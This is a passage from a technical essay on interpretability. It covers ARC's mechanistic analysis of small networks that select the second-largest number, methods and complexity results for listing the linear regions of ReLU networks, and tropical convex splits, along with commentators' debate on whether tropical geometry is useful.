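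The surprise count comes to about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of p, q, r and s was above or below 1, which took 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer wedges took 4 more. These 4 bits look avoidable, because the answers follow from the sizes of p, q, r and s, but they barely affect the total. The two near-equalities in the middle wedges add 11 bits each. Training plausibly needed about as many bits to make those coefficients match, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

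ARC rejects the same brute-force check in a much deeper network because the check would require more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and training cannot have put more bits into the weights than they hold.

### Three numbers: using symmetry

The network for lists of three has 12 ReLU units when written out, and ARC considers even this network too deep to analyze by brute force alone. ARC's analysis instead uses approximate symmetries, which let one check replace several.

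In the hand-built two-number network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of f and g, and so reverses the signs of both scores. Whatever holds in the three wedges with positive x₀ therefore holds in mirror image in the other three, so only three need checking. The trained version has this symmetry only roughly, to the extent that p is close to s, q to r and α to β. Treating it as exact halves the work but introduces a small error. Lists of three have a similar symmetry. The second-largest of three numbers is also the second-smallest, so reversing every sign leaves the right answer in the same position.

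ARC's analysis of this network is in notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Together they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. This is a much weaker result than for the two-number network, where a few operations replaced tens of thousands of samples, even though this network has only 22 more parameters. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the two-number network.

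### Ten numbers: a running maximum in the weights

For lists of ten, ARC gave up on covering all the regions and looked for individual neurons with a recognizable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to form a nearly isolated pair: they feed each other, and no other neuron has a strong connection into them. Their weights are all close to 0, 1 or −1. Rounding them gives

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4),

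neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Let S be the sum of the two neurons before x arrives. Neither can be negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing, and the new value of neuron 2 is simply S. The new value of neuron 4 is ReLU(x − S), which the comparator identity turns into max(x, S) − S. Adding the two gives

S + max(x, S) − S = max(x, S).

So at each step the sum becomes the larger of its old value and the new input. It starts at 0, and therefore always equals the largest input so far, or 0 if every input has been negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum as it stood one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. On the inputs 3, 1, 4, the pair goes through these values:

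| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The 1 fails to beat the 3, so neuron 4 stays at zero. The 4 beats it by 1.

The trained weights perform selection. Neuron 4 compares the largest number so far with the newest number, and the sum passes on the larger of the two. A recurrent network that receives one number at a time can hardly compare them in a balanced tournament. Instead, it compares each new number with the largest so far, so ten numbers need ten rounds.

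### Leaving one number out

A running maximum is not enough to find the second-largest number. Neurons 6 and 7 build on the first pair. They take strong inputs only from neurons 2 and 4 and from the list, and with rounded weights they compute

neuron 6 ← ReLU(neuron 2 − x),

neuron 7 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x).

Neuron 7 compares the new input x with the running maximum S. By the comparator identity, it equals max(S, x) − x, which is the largest number so far, including x, minus x. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison with the old value of neuron 2, which lags one step behind and so does not yet include the input just before x. Neuron 6 therefore equals the largest number so far excluding that previous input, minus x. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

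Suppose a 2 follows the inputs 3, 1, 4. Before it arrives, neuron 2 is 3 and neuron 4 is 1. Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(3 + 1 − 2) = 2, which is the largest of the four numbers minus the last, 4 − 2. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, which is the largest number without the 4, minus the last, 3 − 2. The two neurons differ by the gap between the largest and second-largest numbers.

Neuron 1 goes back one step further. Its rounded rule is

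neuron 1 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 + neuron 6 − neuron 7 − x).

The first two terms add up to the running maximum. In neuron 6 minus neuron 7, the "minus the latest input" parts cancel, which leaves the leave-one-out maximum minus the running maximum. Adding these two results cancels the running maximum, so neuron 1 compares x with the leave-one-out maximum from neuron 6. If the fifth input is 0, neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 hold 4, 0, 1 and 2 when it arrives, and neuron 1 becomes ReLU(4 + 0 + 1 − 2 − 0) = 3. This is the largest of 3, 1, 2 and 0. The 4 is still left out, although it is now two steps back.

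Leaving out any number except the largest does not change the maximum, so only one of the ten leave-one-out maxima is lower than the rest. A full set of these features would therefore give the network the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but the network would still need to find the second-largest number's position. ARC extended the pattern to a hand-built network in which 22 neurons form all ten leave-one-out maxima and use them to reach 99% accuracy.

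Because the running maximum includes a zero, these features cannot represent a second-largest number below zero. With ten Gaussian inputs, the second-largest number is below zero in 11 lists out of 1,024. This is close to the hand-built network's error rate of 1%, though that may be a coincidence.

### Where the analysis stops

ARC deciphered the five neurons with few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are densely connected. Calling such a neuron a comparator would explain nothing, because a would be a weighted sum of perhaps half the network and b a weighted sum of the other half. In neurons 2 and 4, the circuit was visible in the sparse weights near ±1, and could then be written as a readable formula using max-plus algebra. The algebra does not make the dense neurons similarly readable. The hand-built 22-neuron network doesn't help much either, because ARC could not match most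 of the trained neurons to neurons in it. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot be a copy of the hand-built one.

The other obstacle is the rounding. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1. A maximum that arrived first would shrink by 2% at each of the next nine steps, losing 17% of its value by the end. The largest of ten Gaussian numbers is about 1.54 on average, so the loss would be about 0.26, nearly half the average gap between the largest number and the second-largest. Neuron 1 depends on four other neurons, each with its own rounding errors. ARC found that these errors matter more as the neurons become more complex, but its analysis does not track them. A formula that is nearly right for each neuron therefore gives little information about how often the whole network is right, which is why ARC considers its explanation incomplete.

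ARC left open the challenge of estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so a method has to do well on average over many noisy copies of the weights. Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. Ten thousand random lists give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a moment. ARC would regard a method that matches sampling as a major research breakthrough.

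### What readers found

Two readers who commented on ARC's post analyzed the network. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted the total signal that each receives from the other neurons. The fit combined the running maximum and the second-largest number so far (or zero, if that is negative), with weights that depend on how long ago the maximum arrived. It explained 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% for some subsets. ARC's formulas for neurons 1, 6 and 7 have exactly this form. The signal into neuron 6, for instance, is the running maximum, unless the maximum arrived one step ago, in which case it is the second-largest number so far. The fit therefore supports ARC's reading with evidence from observed activations, but the reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce it. The reader had not looked at most of the other neurons and did not know how the network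 tracks the second-largest number's position.

The second reader, Martin Keane, first set every input to zero except the largest two. This raised the accuracy to 100%, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. He then found that disabling almost any neuron hurt the accuracy badly, which rules out the idea that only the five readable neurons matter. This experiment does not test what any neuron computes. A sharper test would replace neuron 6's output with the exact leave-one-out formula and check whether the accuracy holds. Keane also found that neuron 7 makes a fairly clean comparison with the running maximum, as ARC's derivation implies.

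To explain how the network finds the position, Keane proposed that after a large input arrives, the hidden state moves along a spiral as further inputs come in, and the output weights convert the angle reached into scores for the positions. In this account, a second spiral, about a quarter of the size, separates the largest number's position from the runner-up's. If this is right, the angle encodes when a number arrived, and that part of the network can't be described as a list of candidates and comparisons. Keane noticed that the ReLUs switch on or off relatively rarely as the positions and sizes of the two numbers vary, so this mechanism is mostly linear.

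Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close, after "a big detour into tropical geometry". He had settled on working out which ReLUs are on at each step, a pattern that is quite stable once a large input has arrived. With the pattern fixed, each step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the product of the matrices is one linear map from the state when the second of the two large numbers arrives to the final state. One can then analyze this map with standard linear algebra.

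Each pair of positions has its own map, and Keane found a clear difference between the two possible orders. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the map's spectral radius (roughly, the factor by which repeated application would stretch the state) is between 0.76 and 1.05, and only three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. When the largest number comes after, the radius is between 1.37 and 2.91, and a single direction accounts for 87–93% of the variation.

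The only tropical geometry in this final method is the basic fact that a ReLU network is linear while its activation pattern stays fixed. The method describes the network only on lists with two nonzero numbers, where the network makes no mistakes. The network's 4.7% error rate on real lists comes from the inputs that the method sets to zero, so the method in this form cannot estimate the network's accuracy.

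No later solution to ARC's challenge appears to have been published. In mid-2026 an ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", meaning problems where an estimator must use structure that training put into the weights.

### Estimating random networks without samples

ARC has made more progress on networks with no such structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs.

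In the first layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs, which is itself Gaussian. For a unit with weights 3 and 4, the sum has a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The average of ReLU(z) for a Gaussian z with mean zero is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here gives about 1.99. The ReLU outputs are no longer Gaussian, but in a wide random network each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of small contributions, and such a sum is nearly Gaussian again. The method describes these distributions by their cumulants, which it passes from layer to layer. Cumulants include the averages, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

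Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small target errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

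The advantage depends on the weights being random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a Gaussian approximation and corrects for the lowest-order departures from it, but that particular higher-order departures can matter much more in a trained network. In the running-maximum circuit, for example, neuron 7 adds up three quantities instead of hundreds, and two of them, neurons 2 and 4, depend heavily on each other. Neuron 4 is zero unless the latest input is the largest so far, which at the tenth step happens in about one list in ten. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once the weights aren't random.

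The 432-parameter network would be difficult even with random weights. It has 16 neurons and runs for ten steps, and matching sampling on narrow or very deep random networks is still an open problem. It is also recurrent, and in *Competing with sampling*, ARC expected random recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones because reusing the same weights at every step allows interesting structure to arise by chance.

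ARC proposes to fix this with a second process that would build up a description of the structure in the weights during training and give it to the estimator as "advice". ARC first tried this on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, and had a partial solution by late 2025. In 2026 the group's returning executive director, in *Returning to ARC*, put the odds at less than 50-50 that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

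A successful estimator might not help anyone find selection in the weights, because ARC expects that the advice could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a human reader. The estimator could predict the network's 95.3% accuracy without identifying any comparators. The analysis of neurons 2 and 4 does identify a comparator, but it can't predict the accuracy.

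## Listing the linear regions of a trained network

ARC checked its 10-parameter network region by region. Someone looking for selection in another network could likewise list all its regions and the affine function it computes on each. This works perfectly for the maximum of four numbers, where the list has four entries, one per number, and each region contains the inputs for which that number is the largest. Whether it works for other networks depends on how long the list is and whether the regions have a similarly clear meaning.

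### Following hyperplanes through the layers

A first-layer unit switches between off and on where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. This boundary is a hyperplane in input space (a line when there are two inputs). The first layer's hyperplanes cut input space into cells, and within a cell each first-layer unit is either always on or always off. The inputs to the second layer are therefore affine functions of the network's input within each cell, so each second-layer unit also switches along a hyperplane there, but a different one in each cell. A program can cut each cell along its new hyperplanes and repeat this for every later layer. Balestriero and LeCun gave a recursive algorithm of this kind in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024).

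In the six-unit network from the first section, the first layer's boundaries are the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which divide the plane into four quadrants. In the second layer, the only unit that does more than copy has the input y − ReLU(x). Its boundary follows the existing boundary y = 0 for negative x, then bends at the origin and follows y = x for positive x, cutting the upper right quadrant in two. This makes five cells. The network computes −y on three of them, and merging those three leaves three linear regions.

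Other programs start in one region and step across its walls into the neighbouring regions until they find no new ones.

Mixed-integer programming instead treats the activation pattern as an unknown to solve for. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input z, the program contains z = h − s, with h and s nonnegative, and a switch a that is either 0 or 1. It also requires h ≤ Ma and s ≤ M(1 − a) for some large constant M. When a is 1, s must be 0, so h = z. When a is 0, h must be 0. So h is the unit's output, and a records whether the unit is on. A solver finds the combinations of switches that satisfy these constraints, one after another, until none are left. Thiago Serra and co-workers used this method in 2018 to count activation patterns exactly.

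The constant M must be at least as large as any value of z or −z, so this method works only on a bounded set of inputs. Lezeau and colleagues showed how to calculate a box around the origin that is large enough to touch every region. Their calculation uses the Hoffman constant of a system of inequalities, which bounds how far a point can be from the nearest solution, given how badly the point violates the inequalities. The exact constant can take a long time to compute, but an upper bound on it is faster to compute and gives a larger box that also touches every region.

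### The tropical algorithm

Lezeau and colleagues also wrote TropicalNN.jl, an open-source Julia library that can list regions in two ways. The tropical method starts with the network written as one maximum minus another. It deletes redundant terms, then finds the region where each remaining term is the largest in its maximum. It then intersects every region of one maximum with every region of the other.

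The short formula for the six-unit network was max(0, −y, x − y) − max(0, x). Its maxima have three and two linear terms, which gives six combinations. Four of them cover some area:

| Largest term in the first maximum | Largest term in the second | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| 0 | x | x ≥ 0, y ≥ x | −x |
| −y | 0 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −y |
| x − y | x | x ≥ 0, y ≤ x | −y |

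The other two combinations occur only on the lower half of the vertical axis, so the library discards them. The last two pieces in the table have the same output and share a wall, so the library merges them, which leaves three regions. Pieces that touch only at a corner stay separate.

Each test in this procedure is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. To test whether a piece has an interior, the library computes the largest margin ε by which a single point can satisfy all the piece's inequalities. The piece has an interior if ε is positive. With s linear terms in one maximum and t in the other, the procedure may need (st)² tests, so two maxima with 100 terms each could need 100 million.

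The library's other method goes through the network layer by layer, without writing out the whole formula. It resembles the hyperplane method but works with other activation functions made of maxima too.

### Region counts and run times

Lezeau and colleagues first timed the library on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 10 to 60 units, using 30 networks of each size. At width 60, the networks had about 1,800 regions on average, and listing them took tens of seconds.

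This count gives very little information about what the networks compute, because each hidden unit contributes one line, and the number of pieces that lines in general position cut the plane into depends only on how many lines there are. *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021) gives the formula for hyperplanes in any dimension. For 60 lines in the plane, the formula gives 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 pieces, very close to the measured average.

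Adding layers of width 10, up to six in total, also steeply increased the counts and run times. As depth increased, the counts varied more between random networks with the same architecture.

Next, the team trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The networks had one or two hidden layers of four to eight units. A single hidden layer of eight units allows at most 2⁸ = 256 activation patterns, and the number of regions rose only moderately with width. Networks with two hidden layers of eight units, only 16 hidden units in total, averaged more than 10,000 regions, and listing them took on the order of 1,000 seconds. Listing was feasible with 784 inputs, but adding a second layer made it much slower.

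At the larger widths, the networks with one and two hidden layers classified digits about equally well despite their very different region counts. The region counts of two-layer networks of the same size also varied considerably between training runs, while accuracy varied much less.

A full list also shows the shapes of the regions. Lezeau and colleagues tracked a classifier with two inputs and ten hidden units over 200 passes through its training data. The mean area of its bounded regions changed by several orders of magnitude, with occasional spikes, because of a few very large regions. The median area stayed small and fairly stable, and the largest number of corners on any region hardly changed. None of these measurements concerns candidates or comparisons.

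### What counts as one region

A region count depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found that researchers have sometimes mixed definitions up. One published algorithm, for example, merges pieces that touch only at a corner, so it doesn't count the regions that its author defined. The six definitions give the following counts for the six-unit network:

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
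|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if it has an interior | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest possible division into convex pieces | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set on which the output is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | The same for closed sets, which may join along thin slices | 3 |
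| Affine region | All inputs on which the output is the same affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The first two definitions depend on the weights, and the other four depend only on the function. This matters for interpretability because all 24 tournament layouts for the maximum of four numbers have the same four linear regions, but we can distinguish the layouts by their activation regions. By a direct count, each layout has 33 proper activation regions, but the walls between them are in different places from layout to layout. Most of those walls come from the copying units, which switch when a number changes sign, and are unrelated to which number is largest.

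Networks that do almost nothing can also have a huge number of regions. Dmitry Vaintrob's post *On polytopes* gives a simple example, a network that applies one ReLU to each input coordinate separately. With two inputs, its regions are the four quadrants of the plane. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ regions, because each coordinate can be positive or negative independently of the others. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 10²³⁶ regions.

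Balestriero and LeCun's algorithm takes time proportional to the number of regions. Vaintrob considers it misleading to call the algorithm fast on that basis. No algorithm can list 2ᵈ regions in fewer than 2ᵈ steps.

The example also shows that having many regions is not a sign of selection. The network with 2ᵈ regions never compares one input with another, while the maximum of d numbers has only d regions.

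### Counting without listing

Stargalla and colleagues proved that, in general, we are unlikely to be able to count regions without listing them, as we do when we multiply to count the squares on a chessboard.

Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region is easy. Units that switch along the same hyperplane may cancel one another's bends, so the test groups the units by hyperplane and checks whether each group cancels. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. #P is a class of counting problems that includes counting the solutions of a logical formula, and an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in #P. The proof takes a set of hyperplanes through the origin and builds a network with one unit per hyperplane, so the network's regions are exactly the cells between the hyperplanes.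 Counting those cells was already known to be #P-hard.

With two hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-complete under the four definitions that depend only on the function. In other words, it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. The proof turns any formula into a network. Take the formula "not x₁, and (x₁ or x₂)", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network computes

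ReLU(T(x₁, x₂) + 1/3 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)).

The last two terms are penalties for violating the two parts of the formula. The function T is zero when each input is 0 or 1, and negative otherwise. At (0, 1), which makes the formula true, both penalties are zero and the output is 1/3. At each of the other three corners, one penalty is 1, so the output is 0. Away from the corners, T prevents fractional inputs from partly satisfying both conditions. The output is therefore zero except for a small bump around (0, 1). A formula that can never be true gives a network with no bump and only one region, so determining whether the network has a second region also determines whether the formula has a solution.

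The same construction shows that, with two or more hidden layers, checking whether two networks compute the same function is just as hard in general. This affects any attempt to replace a network with a simpler one and prove that the function is unchanged.

Estimating the number of linear regions is not much easier than counting them exactly. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1, which is about a million for 20 inputs. With two hidden layers, the proven factor is smaller but still grows almost exponentially. For one hidden layer, it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable estimate. *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (Charisopoulos and Maragos, 2018) gives a sampling method for a single layer.

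A program can count regions with little memory by going through every combination of on and off units, testing whether each one's region has an interior, and keeping only a running total. Stargalla and colleagues proved that polynomial space is enough for both kinds of activation region, and also for affine regions with a more elaborate search. The time still grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, since 16 units have 65,536 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰.

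These are worst-case results, and the proofs use specially constructed networks. Stargalla and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained by gradient descent have fewer regions than their architecture allows, so faster algorithms might be possible for trained networks.

### The choice in an activation pattern

Even where the regions can be listed, they are useful here only if they reveal something about selection. Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk gave one reason to hope they do in 2018, when they described networks as max-affine spline operators. A max-affine spline is another name for a tropical polynomial. Each ReLU unit is a small example, since it outputs the larger of 0 and its weighted sum z. A max-pooling unit similarly outputs the largest of several inputs. The activation pattern records which term was largest in each unit, so on this view it is a list of argmaxes.

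This view extends to smooth activation functions. *From Hard to Soft*, which Vaintrob discusses, replaces the hard choice with a softmax. For the two terms 0 and z, the softmax gives z the weight eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), so the average output is z·eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ). This is the swish function, a smooth version of ReLU that many language models use. The record of the choice then becomes a set of probabilities, which are close to 50–50 near a boundary.

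A ReLU neuron's choice is usually between passing on its weighted sum and outputting zero. When Vaintrob's example network receives d numbers, its activation pattern records d such choices, none of which is between two inputs. Neuron 4 in ARC's ten-number network also either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, but when it is on, the newest number is larger than the largest one so far. The activation pattern records a single 0 or 1 for the neuron in either case. Neuron 4 compares candidates because of its input weights and the role of its output in the task.

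The winning terms in the full tropical formula are no more reliable as candidates. In the table for the six-unit network, two different pairs of winning terms gave the same output, −y, so the function did not change at the wall between them. A different convex split of the same network could also have different winning terms.

In the last layer of a language model, called the unembedding layer, the choice is clearly between meaningful candidates, the tokens. Each token's score is an affine function of the model's final hidden vector (the list of numbers this layer receives as input). The highest score is therefore a tropical polynomial of that vector with one linear term per token, and each of its regions contains the vectors for which a particular token scores highest. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) describes these regions as cells around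 centres. Each token's centre is half its weight vector, and a hidden vector belongs to the token for which the squared distance to the centre, minus a constant specific to that token, is smallest.

The open question is whether selection also happens in earlier layers. Ma and Wolfinger take a hidden vector from the middle of the model, block further information from other tokens, and run the vector through the remaining layers, then label it with the highest-scoring token in the final output. This shows which token the vector would lead to, but not whether the model compared that token with others in earlier layers.

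Ma and Wolfinger also tested whether the cells capture meaning better than other geometric descriptions of tokens, by training simple classifiers to separate animal words from plant words. In Phi-2, the error rate was 11.1% using the cells, against 12.1% and 14.5% for two alternatives, with standard deviations of five to six percentage points across runs. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the alternatives did better, with 8.7% against 10.8% for the cells. These differences are too small to show much. They also say that counting regions does not by itself make a model interpretable.

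### Noise and curvature

Vaintrob objects to the amount of computation needed to list regions, and he also argues that individual regions are mostly noise. Suppose you approximate the curve y = sin(x) by picking random points on it and joining them with straight lines. The lengths of the segments depend on which points you picked, so you can learn almost nothing about the sine function from them. Vaintrob says that real ReLU networks place their bends in a similarly haphazard way.

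The MNIST experiments are consistent with this argument, since networks with similar accuracy had very different numbers of regions. But the argument is weaker when the target function has bends. The maximum of two numbers bends exactly where they are equal, and a network that computes it accurately must have a bend close to that line. Neuron 4's boundary is also in a place that matters for the task. In a larger trained network, however, such boundaries would be mixed in with many others that come only from approximation, and a list of regions would not be enough to tell them apart.

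Vaintrob does think regions are informative collectively. A curve made of straight segments needs more of them where it turns sharply, so the density of regions is a rough measure of curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. He cites *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, by Humayun and co-workers, which found that regions are dense around the training examples early in training and later become dense along the boundaries between classes.

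Vaintrob compares this to small magnets glued to a loose trampoline, with a large magnet switched on underneath. At first each small magnet makes its own bump or dip. As the tension spreads, neighbouring magnets of the same polarity merge into flat plateaus, and the sharp bends move to the edges between them. The analogy explains the observation without giving any individual region a meaning. Vaintrob would rather measure the curvature more directly, with statistical tools that don't rely on exact polytopes.

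### Region statistics in language models

Black, Sharkey and colleagues, at the company Conjecture, are more optimistic about regions. In their "polytope lens", the basic unit of meaning in a network is a group of neighbouring activation regions. Two regions that share a wall usually differ in the state of a single ReLU, so the network treats inputs on either side of the wall almost the same way.

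Black and colleagues tested the idea on the language model GPT-2 and the image classifier InceptionV1. When they grouped similar internal activations together, most groups had one recognizable theme, such as strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Grouping by activation pattern alone, which leaves out how strongly each unit is on, also worked. Directions found in the activations with a standard technique that ignores region boundaries mostly had a single meaning too. The regions therefore carried information about meaning but weren't needed to find it. The groups consist of inputs that the model treats alike, and this isn't evidence that the model compares anything.

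A more practical use is detecting toxic text. Vaintrob discusses *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, though he warns that he may have misunderstood its method. By his account, the researchers ran text through a Llama model, computed summary statistics of which units were on, such as averages and correlations, and trained a small separate network to recognize toxic text from these statistics. He compares the statistics to temperature or pressure, which describe a gas without describing its individual molecules.

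He again uses curvature to explain why this works. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer, to train chat models to avoid toxic output. Vaintrob suspects that RLHF works more like memorizing special cases than the original training did. If so, the model's function should curve sharply where RLHF determines its behaviour and be smoother where the underlying model's behaviour remains. Statistics related to curvature could then separate texts that are hard for the model itself to classify. He predicts that a single measure of region density would already capture much of the signal, so measuring it would be a simple test of his explanation.

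If he is right, region statistics can be useful in a large model even when individual regions are noise. But they are of little use for finding selection, because a comparison between two candidates may depend on one boundary, which is lost in an average over thousands of units. A classifier that uses such averages also cannot identify the candidates or locate the comparison in the network.

### Is tropical geometry the wrong tool?

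In a footnote, Vaintrob compared applying tropical geometry to networks with looking for DNA patterns in the stars. Two commenters disagreed.

One commenter, who claimed to be the only enthusiast for tropical geometry in AI alignment, argued that a convex split might be useful because convex functions are much easier to analyse than piecewise linear functions in general. The commenter agreed that networks need a probabilistic treatment, but saw no conflict between that and thinking in polytopes. They thought only an expert who researched the question in depth could settle it.

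The other, David Holmes, thought it reasonable to look for applications because tropical geometers have studied piecewise linear functions closely. He suggested polyhedral currents, which record where the walls are and how much the slope changes at each one. This addresses a weakness of plain region lists, in which a slight bend counts as much as a sharp one. Vaintrob replied that ordinary currents, the version for general functions, would serve the same purpose, and Holmes agreed.

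Vaintrob's main answer was that piecewise linearity is incidental. Networks use ReLU because it is good enough to approximate any function, and other activation functions often work better. He also argued that algebraic geometry, which includes tropical geometry, is poorly suited to long chains of composed functions, especially approximate ones. It fits trained networks poorly for a second reason, which is that it studies questions with exact answers, while the regions of a trained network are partly random. He could not imagine a useful way to define a polynomial of degree "approximately 5". The first commenter replied that algebraic geometry does contain approximate and average statements, such as the Weil conjectures on counting solutions of equations over finite fields. Holmes agreed that an approximate degree of 5 feels unnatural.

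ARC's trouble with rounding errors in the ten-number network supports Vaintrob's point about approximation. His point that ReLU is incidental matters less for a tool intended only for ReLU networks, though if he is right, the tool would have limited use on current language models.

Vaintrob said he could change his mind if tropical geometry produced a nontrivial concrete prediction or idea about networks. He would also be somewhat more sympathetic if it had proved useful in linear programming, and Holmes found a paper that applies it to the complexity of linear programming. Neither commenter offered a prediction about a trained network. The most specific proposal in the thread was the convex split, which avoids one problem with region lists because every region within each half is convex and belongs to exactly one linear term.

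## Splitting a network into two convex functions and reading their terms

A convex split writes a network's output as F − G, where F and G are each a maximum of linear terms. If the terms of F are the candidates that the network compares, we can find selection by reading them. For the maximum of four numbers, the split max(a, b, c, d) − 0 has one term per candidate, but an algorithm that starts from the weights produces a different split of the same function.

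### Carrying two maxima through the layers

The algorithm is the two-pile recipe from the first section, applied to a whole layer at a time. Here F and G are lists with one maximum for each output of the previous layer. W⁺ contains the layer's positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative weights with their signs removed, and both have zeros elsewhere. With the biases in a vector β, the algorithm computes

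P = W⁺F + W⁻G + β,

N = W⁺G + W⁻F,

and then, except in the output layer, sets F to max(P, N) and G to N.

Taking the larger of two maxima adds their numbers of terms. Adding two maxima multiplies the numbers, which causes most of the growth.

Consider the tournament for four numbers that pairs a with b and c with d. The unit ReLU(a − b) gets F = max(a, b) and G = b. The counts then grow as follows, before any merging of duplicate terms:

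| Step | Terms in F | Terms in G |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit in the first layer | 2 | 1 |
| Second layer, unit comparing the two winners | 16 | 8 |
| Second layer, ReLU(max(c, d)) | 6 | 2 |
| Second layer, ReLU(−max(c, d)) | 6 | 4 |
| Output | 384 | 96 |
| Output without duplicate and redundant terms | 25 | 10 |

Collecting the pieces by hand gives

G = b + 3d + max(0, b) + 3·max(0, d) + max(0, c, d) + max(c, d),

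F = G + max(a, b, c, d).

Only the last part of F makes the selection, since everything else appears in both F and G and cancels. On the inputs (3, 1, 4, 2), the winning term of F is 2b + 3c + 6d = 26, and the winning term of G is 2b + 2c + 6d = 22. Their difference is c, the correct answer. The winning term of F alone gives no reason to pick out c, because d has the largest coefficient.

The extra pieces depend on the weights. The pieces max(0, b) and max(0, d) come from copying units, and max(c, d) is a first-round comparison. If the bracket pairs a with c and b with d instead, b and c swap places in G, so different layouts give different terms for the same function.

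### A candidate that the network ignores

Adding any convex function to both halves changes the terms but not the network. Lezeau and colleagues give a small example:

max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x) = max(0, y).

The first half is max(0, x) + max(0, y), so subtracting the second half, max(0, x), leaves only max(0, y). The first half is the maximum of four terms, 0, x, y and x + y, and each is the largest in one quadrant of the plane. Each term of the second half is also the largest somewhere, so deleting redundant terms from each half separately removes nothing.

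The function's output does not depend on x, even though x appears in the first half as a candidate for the maximum, alongside 0, y and x + y. At x = 5 and y = −1, x is the largest term in both halves, so the output is 5 − 5 = 0. Raising x to 6 adds 1 to both halves and leaves the output at 0.

The same trick can plant a comparison in a network that only copies its input:

x = max(x + y, x + z) − max(y, z).

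Both convex functions now seem to compare y with z, although the output doesn't depend on y or z. By contrast, the earlier copying formula involved only the number that the network copied.

Classifiers have the same problem. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar, 2024) studies yes-or-no classifiers that answer yes when F − G is positive. The classifier's answers don't determine which candidates F and G contain, because adding the same convex function to both changes the candidates in each and leaves every answer the same.

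### Looking for the simplest split

One possible remedy is to use a canonical split, with nothing unnecessary in either convex function. In *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024) describe the possible splits using the walls between linear regions. They assign each wall a number measuring the change in slope across it, positive where the function bends upward and negative where it bends downward. David Holmes's polyhedral currents would record the same data.

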